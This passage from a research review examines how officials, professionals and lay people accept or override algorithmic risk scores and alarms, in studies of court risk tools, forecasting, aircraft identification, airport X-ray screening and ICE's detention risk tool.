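Someone who first estimated 40 percent, saw advice of 60 percent and settled on 45 percent moved 5 of a possible 20 points, a weight of 0.25. Most people moved little, and 79 percent gave the advice a weight below 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 6 percent more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12 percent more than the survey's. The difference between the algorithm and the judge was significant on this measure but not on a simpler one, the distance between the final estimate and the advice.

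Respondents' stated opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used this one. One respondent wrote that algorithms are not very reliable for predicting human behavior, yet changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but gave this one no weight. An agency that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

In another scenario, respondents played a judge deciding whether to issue a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. An anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program had identified the suspect, and each was described as 75 percent sure. Support for the warrant was about 5 percent higher with the eyewitness or the program than with the informant. Kennedy and colleagues write in their introduction that respondents relied on the program more than on eyewitnesses, but their results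 show nearly identical effects for the two.

The algorithm was least persuasive on sentencing. Respondents read about a first-time drug defendant for whom state guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years. An adviser rated him a low risk and recommended two years. Respondents exceeded this recommendation by more, in effect a larger upward override, when it came from a judge or an algorithm than when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor. One explanation the researchers offer is that leniency is more convincing from a prosecutor, who would normally want a longer sentence. Another is that people accept software for forecasts but not for judgments about punishment.

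None of the three scenarios tested accuracy. The reoffending measure also ignores direction, because it counts a 5-point increase and a 5-point decrease equally.

### Whether people can tell when a score is wrong

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) could check the accuracy of predictions because they used profiles of real US defendants whose outcomes were known. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read 25 short profiles and estimated, in steps of 10 percent, the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a tool the researchers had built to resemble those that courts use.

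Participants earned up to $2 extra for accuracy. The reward for each estimate was

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who broke the terms of release and 0 for one who did not. An estimate of 30 percent earns 0.91 if the defendant complies and 0.51 if the defendant does not, so the best strategy is to report one's honest estimate.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
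|---|---|---|
| **People without the score** | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| **People with the score** | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| **The score alone** | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped participants, but they would have done better by copying it. They matched it in 41 percent of estimates, went higher in 27 percent and lower in 32 percent. An estimate that matches the score does exactly as well as the score, so the whole shortfall came from the overrides, which on balance made predictions worse.

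More confident participants were less accurate. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the 25 defendants they saw. Judging its accuracy was hard because 25 cases are few and participants had no running tally of who had reoffended.

In a follow-up later in 2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people estimate the same pretrial risk and 732 estimate the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. People who saw the score and then learned the true outcome after every estimate did not reliably outperform people who had no score, though people who saw the score without this feedback did. This may be because people lose confidence in a model after watching it err, as Dietvorst and colleagues found. People who made their own estimate first, then saw the score and revised,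 did best on both tasks. Participants in every condition failed to judge the score's accuracy well or to rely on it more when it was more accurate.

Other experiments on predicting reoffending had similar results. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose work Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarize, found that people did not significantly change their decisions in response to an algorithm, even when they received feedback about its high accuracy or were paid for correct predictions. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that online respondents were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts. Green and Chen point out that this result depends on pooling many people's predictions, and that individuals did worse than the tool. The individual result is more relevant to security screening, where one reviewer normally handles each file.

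### Selective adherence

To test for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent, which left 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
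|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both kinds of advice, 12.3 percent of citizens dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 percent dismissed the Dutch one. The difference is significant on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.042), but not on the more usual two-sided test (*p* = 0.083). It also lost significance when the researchers dropped people who had misread the task.

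Almost all of the gap came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. This is very weak evidence that people follow software selectively, and it does not support the researchers' suspicion that software makes the bias worse.

Civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They were significantly less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, so they made more downward overrides for the minority group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits scandal, which had hurt families of foreign descent most, had made officials alert to discrimination. They also find it plausible that officials gave the answers they thought acceptable because the panel was linked to the government. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

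Green and Chen found clearer differences in their court experiment, where the profiles stated each defendant's race.

| Estimate compared with the score | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black defendants** | 30.0% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| **White defendants** | 22.0% | 40.8% | 37.2% |

Participants agreed with the score equally often for both groups, and the difference lay entirely in the direction of their overrides.

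These overrides may have causes other than prejudice. Once the researchers accounted for other details, race had no significant relationship with them. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were young, faced a violent charge, or had more prior arrests, convictions or missed court dates, and Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average. The score already included age, charge and record, so participants were counting them twice.

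Race did have a direct effect in another comparison, which looked at defendants whose score was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it. For these defendants, the score pulled estimates upward about 26 percent more strongly if they were Black than if they were white, and race remained significant after the researchers controlled for the defendants' records. This fits selective adherence, which predicts that people will accept unfavorable information about one group more readily than about another. However, the participants were online workers, and the results from Dutch civil servants are a reason not to assume that officials would do the same.

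### Explanations

If reviewers misjudge scores because they can't see how the software reached them, explanations should help, but earlier research gave mixed results. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes and another, by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect advice.

The null result for explanations doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The best estimate is that an explanation raised officers' trust by 0.13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.40, and the top of that range is as large as the effect of congruence. A good explanation should raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in mistaken ones, but the experiment couldn't test for this because it had no right answers.

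Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, did define correct answers for their task. They recruited 12 Dutch police officers who had retired in the previous five years, and 180 members of the public. Over eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, picked a spot on a map for police patrols, saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision within three minutes. The assistant's choice came with no explanation or with one in text, graphics or both. The explanations covered the main factors, the assistant's confidence, gaps in its data and similar past cases. Participants gained 10 points for each correct choice and lost 10 for each wrong one.

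The researchers measured appropriate trust in several ways, including whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. No type of explanation improved any of these measures for the public. The retired officers who received both text and graphics reported more trust than the other officers, averaging 61 against 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but they did not make better decisions. There were only 12 officers across four conditions, so one or two unusual people could have produced the difference in trust.

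On average, the officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds and the public in three. The assistant was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so the officers did no better than someone who always followed the assistant, and worse than someone who always followed the notes. However, the researchers assigned the right answers themselves to create different combinations of good and bad advice, and they acknowledge that nobody could prove the correct patrol location in real life.

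Participants' comments suggest why the explanations made so little difference. Half of the officers wrote that they reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's recommendation. Twelve members of the public said that they accepted the assistant's answer when its explanation was hard to follow. Two comments raised objections that an explanation of the factors behind a map could hardly have answered. One retired officer wrote that nobody can train a system to do police work, and the paper's title quotes a related comment that explanations cannot create trust in a system with a fundamental bias.

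In the larger follow-up by Green and Chen, one group saw the score with an explanation of which facts had notably raised or lowered it, partly so that they would not count those facts again. Both this group and people who saw only the score made better estimates than people with no score. Even with the explanation, participants could not judge the score's accuracy, and racial differences in how they used it remained.

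### How the designs compare

| Experiment | Participants | Stakes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | Hypothetical | None |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,509 citizens, 1,345 civil servants | Hypothetical | None |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 1,019 police and legal professionals | Hypothetical | Not tested |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers, 180 members of the public | Points and a bonus for top scorers | Set by the researchers |
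| Green and Chen, first study | 554 online workers | Up to $2 for accuracy | Real court outcomes |

The best evidence on accuracy comes from lay people rather than officials. Whether that matters seems to depend on what the experiment measures. In a similar reoffending experiment that Kennedy and colleagues had run earlier on a national sample of the public, 72 percent of participants gave advice less than half weight, close to the 79 percent among professionals. Both groups also gave the algorithm 6 percent more weight than the judge. Lay people may therefore be a fair stand-in for officials in measuring how far people shift their estimates toward advice. Ethnicity had opposite effects on how Dutch citizens and civil servants used a score, but the two groups took part almost a year apart, one before a national scandal and the other after it.

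Because Green and Chen used real outcomes, the selective labels problem limited them to defendants whom courts had released. About 30 percent of that population broke the terms of release, so a participant who read 25 profiles would typically have seen seven or eight violators. None of the five experiments reproduced the long run of false alarms that a cargo targeter sees.

Participants in the court experiment also had little chance to improve on the score by overriding it. They saw the five facts that the score used, plus the defendant's race and gender, and couldn't find out more. A targeter can phone the buyer or look up the company, and the experiment couldn't measure how much such checks help.

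## Experiments with military, intelligence and airport security personnel

Airport screeners can check an automated alarm by studying the X-ray image. In experiments, researchers plant simulated bombs in the images, so they know which alarms are correct and which overrides are mistakes. Experiments in which national security professionals forecast events or army cadets identify aircraft can also show, to some extent, which overrides are mistakes. Professionals ignore good advice in some of these studies but handle advice better than the public does in others.

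### Forecasts by national security professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, recruited 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and 301 workers on Mechanical Turk. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Participants could revise their answers after seeing advice. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the numbers were the same.

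The experiment measured weight of advice, which Kennedy and colleagues also used with police and legal professionals. In earlier research, people typically gave advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35, moving about a third of the way toward it. People would usually do better with a weight of 0.5 when the adviser is a randomly chosen person, because averaging two people's guesses cancels out some of their errors. The forecasts in this experiment were averages from a public tournament with thousands of entrants, so they arguably deserved a weight above 0.5.

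The lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the usual 0.3. As in Kennedy and colleagues' study, the measure does not show whether they leaned toward higher or lower estimates of risk.

To find out what this cost them, Logg and colleagues used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event works out as

2 × (estimate − outcome)²

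where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The table applies it to an invented forecaster who starts at 60 percent on every question.

| Weight given to the advice | Tesla (advice 20%, did not happen) | Sanctions (advice 12%, happened) | Brexit (advice 54%, happened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
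| **0.5** | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| **1** | 0.08 | 1.55 | 0.42 |

Ignoring the advice would have hurt accuracy on the Tesla question and greatly improved it on the sanctions question. In the experiment, professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from people. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the lay people were significantly more accurate, and Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals were less accurate because they discounted it.

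There is good evidence that the professionals moved less toward the advice, but weaker evidence that this made them less accurate. The evidence of harm rests on three events, one of which happened on December 29, 2016, two days before the deadline. Anyone who had copied the advice on all three questions would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering 50 percent every time. With three other events, the professionals' reluctance might have reduced their accuracy much more, or not at all. The two groups also differed in sex and age. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, and the professionals were seven years older on average.

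### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Unlike a forecaster, a soldier who gets advice about an aircraft can check it immediately, by looking at the picture. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults on such a task, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

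In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a supposed team member, and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to news about it into a single index, and estimated how often people at each level would switch after AI advice:

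| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Combined index** | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The hump appears in every row, which supports the prediction about switching. These figures combine switches to correct and incorrect recommendations, so they don't show whether the people at the peak relied on AI too much. The right-hand column is also based on few people. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1.

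Participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Participants who did better in practice had less reason to take the advice, and they switched their answers less.

### West Point cadets

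In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. It counted switching to an incorrect recommendation as automation bias and failing to switch to a correct one as algorithm aversion.

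| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of rounds** | 1,592 | 516 |
| **Switched to an incorrect recommendation** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Did not switch to a correct recommendation** | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The difference in automation bias is statistically significant. These percentages are shares of all rounds, and the AI was right in about half of them. For the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

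The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the rounds, the 45 percent of all rounds counted as algorithm aversion would be about nine in ten of those with a correct recommendation. Many of these participants probably had no reason to switch, because their first answer was already right. The analysis appears to have included such cases. With five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 702 people should produce about 1,560 rounds and 236 cadets about 524, close to the totals in the table. The totals should have been far smaller if the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but agreement between the participant and the AI could account for most of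 that gap.

The cadets may have shown less automation bias only because they were less willing to switch their answers, since a person who never switches can never follow wrong advice. The paper gives two sets of overall switching rates, 14 percent for cadets against 23 percent for the public in one and about 7 against 12 percent in the other, and in both the cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often. But a general reluctance to switch should also have made them miss more correct recommendations than the public did, and they missed about the same share.

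A more likely explanation is that the cadets could tell when the AI was wrong. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and found that these scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

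Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Cadets did not respond significantly differently to AI and human advisers. This is consistent with their survey answers, which showed that they were more excited about AI than the public was but less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people.

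Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and instruction in AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The training was not randomly assigned, and West Point selects its students. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male, compared with 72 percent for the cadets.

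Cadets are also an imperfect stand-in for officers. They were students in a required international relations course, with an average age under 23, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They had never spent months watching a system give false alarms or had to answer to a commander for a wrong call. The experiment could not produce omission errors, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. The paper does not separate upward changes, from "friend" to "enemy", from downward ones, although mistakes in the two directions have very different consequences for the people in the aircraft.

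### Airport screeners and explosives alarms

Screeners have long experience of false alarms. At many airports, software examines the X-ray image of each cabin bag and puts a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. In most countries, a marked bag goes straight to a second officer, who searches it by hand or tests it for traces of explosives. Elsewhere, the screener first examines the framed area on the screen and may clear the bag. Clearing a marked bag is a downward override, and sending an unmarked bag for a search is an upward one.

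Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners on simulated bags with three versions of this software. One resembled the machines then in use, and one raised fewer false alarms but found fewer explosives. The last imitated a policy of switching the software on for only a quarter of bags. A summary in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research center for airport security, gives the rates:

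| Simulated software | Explosives it marks | Harmless bags it marks | Share of its alarms that are correct | Share of its alarms that screeners accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current type** | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| **Few false alarms** | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| **On for a quarter of bags** | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns show that screeners accepted about as large a share of the alarms as were correct, but they did not always accept the right ones. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones. With the current type of software, however, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like any harmless lump of organic material. If the software marks 86 percent of explosives and the screener clears half of those, 43 percent are caught. Even if the screener spots everything the software misses,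 the total is only 57 percent, so for this kind of threat the downward overrides lose more detections than the screener's own searching can add.

The results were different for complete bombs, whose parts are recognizable. Screeners found between 79 and 88 percent of them with every version of the software. The weakest version marked only 21 percent, so most of the finds made with it were correct upward overrides.

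The downward overrides also reduced unnecessary searches. Screeners cleared most of the false alarms, so they sent about as many harmless bags for a search with the current type of software as with the two versions that raised a quarter as many false alarms. An airport that searched every marked bag would search a fifth of its harmless ones, which CASRA considers impractical.

Correct alarms were much more common in the experiment than they are at work. CASRA reports that tests insert simulated explosives into 1 to 2 percent of the images at real checkpoints. If 15 of every 1,000 bag images contain them, the current type of software will mark about 13 of these, along with 197 images of harmless bags. Only 6 percent of its alarms will then be correct, and nearly all of those will be tests. If screeners still accept alarms in proportion to how often they are correct, they will dismiss far more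 correct alarms at work than they did in the experiment.

### Harder images

The finding about bare explosives suggests that screeners use alarms worst when they most need them. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested this in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* by hiding bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices. They randomly divided 100 screeners into three groups. Two groups saw the devices in separate trays, one with software that marked possible bombs and one without it. The third group also had the software but saw the devices inside packed bags, where they are harder to inspect. For both groups that had it, the software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. The screeners knew its error rates and had practiced with feedback on whether their answers were right.

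| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alarms dismissed** | 42% | 54% |
| **False alarms dismissed** | 87% | 92% |
| **Unmarked bombs missed** | 60% | 82% |
| **All bombs caught (calculated from the rates above)** | about 54% | about 39% |

The software alone caught 75 percent of the bombs. When the devices were in trays, screeners with the software found more bombs than screeners without it, but fewer than they would have found by accepting every alarm. In Green and Chen's study, people estimating the risk of defendants also did better with an algorithm's help than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

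When images were harder to interpret, screeners dismissed more correct alarms, which are mistaken downward overrides, and missed more of the bombs that the software had failed to mark. The same screeners made both errors, so a general tendency to trust machines too much or too little can't explain the result. A screener who can't make out the contents of a laptop may assume the bag is harmless because most bags are, whether or not the software has marked them.

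Huegli and colleagues describe the bombs that both the software and the screeners missed as omission errors, caused by relying too much on the software. Overreliance probably explains some of these misses, but screeners would have missed others even without the software, because these bombs were hard to see. Each screener was shown only four bombs that the software had not marked.

By the odds rule given earlier in this report, a screener's dismissal of an alarm was weak evidence that the bag was safe. With devices in trays, an alarm had odds of 12:34 of being correct. Screeners dismissed 42 percent of correct alarms and 87 percent of false ones, so a dismissal had a likelihood ratio of 0.42 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.48. That lowers the odds to roughly 1:6, so about one in seven of the marked bags they cleared contained a bomb. With devices in bags, the share was about one in six. Bombs are far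 rarer at a real checkpoint, so the share there would be tiny, but a dismissal would be no stronger as evidence.

### Alarms in the wrong place

An alarm for one kind of threat can also lead screeners to miss another kind. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analyzed the results of 99 screeners who looked for bombs, guns and knives with software that marks only explosives. In one group, every wrong alarm was on a harmless bag, while in another, every wrong alarm was a "miscue", meaning that the software marked a harmless item in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Another group saw a mixture of the two.

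Screeners who saw miscues found knives about 8 percentage points less often than those who did not. Miscues alone did not significantly reduce detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognize. Screeners may have missed knives because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. A screener who does this can correctly decide that there is no bomb, clear the bag and let a knife through. Wrongly accepting the alarm would have led to a search that might have found the knife. The experiment counted a knife as found only if the screener clicked on it, so rejecting a bag because of the frame did not count as finding the knife inside.

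The bombs were not inside electronic devices this time, and all three groups of screeners found at least 90 percent of them, although the software marked only 75 percent. The screeners must therefore have found at least 60 percent of the unmarked bombs, compared with 18 to 40 percent in the 2022 experiment. They also accepted correct alarms far more often than wrong ones. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence that the screeners were not complacent. They think screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

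### Removing the downward override

If screeners clear too many of the bags that software marks, an airport can have every marked bag searched instead. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two international airports with no software, with software that leaves the decision to the screener, and with software that sends every marked bag for a search. Automatic searches gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms, an increase the researchers considered acceptable.

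The 2022 experiment gives a rough idea of the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Suppose the screeners had accepted every alarm and kept making the same upward overrides on unmarked images. With devices in trays, they would have caught about 85 percent of the bombs, up from 54 percent, and sent about 17 percent of the harmless images for a search, up from 9 percent. With devices in bags, detection would have roughly doubled to 80 percent, and false alarms would have risen from about 4 to 12 percent. These estimates assume that screeners would examine unmarked images as carefully as before, which they might not do if the software seemed to have taken over the job.

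CASRA recommends automatic searches, or clear instructions to search every marked bag, whenever fewer than half of the alarms are correct. It says airports can probably do this without extra staff if the software marks about 5 percent of bags, a rate that newer computed tomography scanners may achieve. Screeners could no longer clear a marked bag without a search, but they would still have to inspect every image and could send unmarked bags to be searched, because the software misses some bombs and does not look for guns or knives.

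### Why professionals discount advice in some studies and not in others

The two papers' conclusions differ partly because the experiments used different scoring. A professional who ignored all advice would get the worst possible result in the forecasting experiment (a weight of advice of 0) and the best possible result in the West Point experiment (an automation bias rate of 0). The forecasters and the cadets may have behaved more alike than the conclusions suggest.

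Being able to check the advice also matters. The best evidence comes from the experiment with electronic devices, because the researchers assigned the easy and hard images at random. With the same software and the same bombs, screeners made better use of alarms when they could see the contents clearly. The cadets' results fit this pattern, since the comparison used only rounds in which the picture could settle the question. The national security professionals could check a forecast only against their own opinion, and they stayed close to it.

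Distrust of algorithms does not explain the professionals' behavior well, because they also discounted human advice. They had not seen this algorithm make mistakes, either. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 66 percent of lay participants chose to bet on an algorithm's estimate rather than their own before seeing how either performed. The professionals may have had more confidence in themselves. That confidence can be justified, as it was for screeners looking for complete bombs, but people who forecast political events may wait months or years to learn how accurate their judgment is.

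False alarms better explain the screeners' decisions. In the 2020 experiment, screeners accepted alarms more often when a larger share of the alarms was correct. In the 2022 experiment, screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust in the software had no significant relationship with how often they followed it.

How much screeners gain from advice depends on their experience. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well, so software helped them only with bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved substantially on both. An experienced screener may therefore reasonably consider a tool useless for most bombs, even though a new colleague depends on it.

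None of these experiments randomly assigned professionals to receive training or not, so the evidence on training is indirect. The screeners in the 2022 experiment held official certificates, knew the software's hit and false alarm rates, and had just completed 56 practice images with feedback. They still dismissed about half of the software's correct alarms. A screener can know how often a tool is right without knowing which of its alarms to believe, and this kind of practice did not teach the screeners to spot a bomb inside a laptop.

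## Override records from US immigration detention

Records from US immigration detention cover more than a million real decisions to hold or free people. They show that immigration officials have rejected recommendations to release people, or to let them pay a bond, far more often than recommendations to detain them. Unlike the airport experiments, the records rarely show whether a decision was right.

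### The Risk Classification Assessment

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people the government is trying to deport. ICE is supposed to hold only those who might flee or endanger the public, unless the law makes detention mandatory. After a critical review in 2009, ICE built a scoring tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. It tested the tool in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Reformers hoped the tool would reduce the detention of low-risk people. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed how it works from documents they obtained through information requests and a lawsuit.

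An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as a serious illness or a pregnancy. The software then checks whether the law requires detention. Next it adds up points separately for danger to the public and for flight risk. The danger points come mostly from the person's criminal record, while the flight risk points originally depended largely on interview answers about family, home and work. The software converts each total into a rating of low, medium or high. Under the original rules, two traffic offenses in the past five years were enough for a medium danger rating.

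The two ratings produced one of four results: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, or no recommendation, which left the choice to a supervisor. The officer must state whether they agree and, if not, why. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision. The department's inspector general counted 178 data fields and found that the process could add several hours to a person's intake (DHS OIG, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, 2015).

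Nobody has published evidence that the ratings are accurate. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, and received none. The inspector general found that ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release. It is therefore unclear whether officials are right when they override a low rating.

Evans and Koulish found one mistake that can be established without outcome data. The software treated some people with removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. An official who accepted that classification made a commission error about the person's legal position, regardless of the person's risk.

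### The first 17 months

From July 30, 2012 to the end of 2013, ICE made 228,095 decisions with the tool, and officials overrode 49,861 of its recommendations. This is the source of the often-cited override rate of about 22 percent (21.9, to be exact). An appendix to the inspector general's report sets the recommendations against the final decisions:

| Tool's recommendation | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released | Total |
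|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detain without bond** | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 119,674 |
| **Detain, but offer bond** | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 64,892 |
| **Release** | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 1,558 |
| **None (official decides)** | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | 41,971 |

By these figures, 43,476 overrides, or 87 percent, were upward, and nearly all of those were refusals to offer a bond. Officials agreed with 98 percent of recommendations to detain without bond, but refused to offer a bond in 66 percent of the cases where the tool recommended one. They also overrode a third of the release recommendations, which were very rare.

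The 21.9 percent rate somewhat understates how often officials disagreed, because it includes 41,971 cases with no recommendation that officials could override. Without them, the rate is 26.8 percent.

In the same cases, officials left to decide for themselves released 30 percent of people and offered bond to another 29 percent, which shows that they were not determined to detain everyone. Almost two thirds of the 19,586 total releases came from this group, while only 1,039 followed a recommendation to release.

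Officials in New York City released more people than the tool recommended releasing. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analyzed the city field office's records for people whom the law allowed it to release. In 2013 the tool recommended release for 61 of them, and the office released 960. Many of the other people released were probably among the 1,181 whose cases the tool had left to supervisors, so their releases were not necessarily downward overrides. Still, a national tendency toward harsher decisions evidently did not extend to every office or kind of case.

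### Editing the tool to match its users

The override rate was only 7.6 percent between January and August 2014, according to the inspector general's 2015 report. In that report, ICE attributes the low rate to changes it made to the tool in August 2013 and January 2014. ICE used the override rate as one measure of the tool's performance, but it also told the inspector general that some overrides were desirable.

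*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) describes the memo announcing the January changes, in which ICE said it wanted the recommendations to match its priorities and the decisions its staff were already making, so that supervisors would need to override less often. The new rules gave more weight to criminal records, and fewer people received a low danger rating. Officials who had overridden recommendations upward under the old rules could now detain similar people by agreeing with the software.

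Editing the tool could have roughly halved the 2012–13 override rate without changing any official's decision. If the tool had recommended detention without bond for all 64,892 people for whom it actually recommended a bond, and officials had made the same decisions, overrides would have fallen from 49,861 to 24,837, and the rate from 21.9 to 10.9 percent. Nearly 98 percent of the remaining overrides would have been downward. An auditor who saw only the edited tool's records would conclude that these officials were unusually lenient.

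With the August 2013 change, the software began to issue automatic decisions to detain people facing expedited removal, a fast form of deportation, and field offices could skip the usual approval. If ICE counted these as decisions, they may also have lowered the override rate, because each one added an agreement that no official had actively made.

ICE rewrote the rules again in February 2015, after the Obama administration announced new enforcement priorities. It replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with others, such as whether a person had entered the country after January 1, 2014. A medium rating on both scales, which had once left the decision to a supervisor, now led to a recommendation to detain, and only people rated low on both could be recommended for release. Bond recommendations ended in about the same month, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil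 Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020).

One of the 2015 edits made the tool more lenient by no longer counting minor traffic offenses toward the danger rating. The documents link the 2015 changes mainly to the new priorities, so the case that ICE edited the tool to reduce dissent is strongest for January 2014.

Changing the tool to match officers' overrides could improve it if the overrides were correcting its mistakes. If the overrides were wrong, the changed tool would repeat those errors and give them the authority of a risk score. ICE did not have the outcome data to tell which was the case. The inspector general objected that ICE's performance measures tested whether recommendations matched the decisions officers would have made anyway.

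### Measuring punitive bias

Koulish and Calvo had records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, made with 19 successive versions of the tool, many of which differed little. They use "dissent" to mean that an officer or supervisor objected to the tool's recommendation. To find out whether officers leaned toward detention, they compared how often officers dissented in cases with low and high danger ratings. They call officers punitively biased if the officers dissent more often in the low-rated cases and measured differences between the two groups of cases cannot explain the gap.

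An example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a strict office dissents in 30 percent of its cases and a relaxed office in 10 percent, whatever the rating. If the strict office handles three quarters of the low-rated cases and a quarter of the high-rated ones, overall dissent will be 25 percent for low ratings and 15 percent for high ones. The 10-point gap comes entirely from how the cases were divided between the offices.

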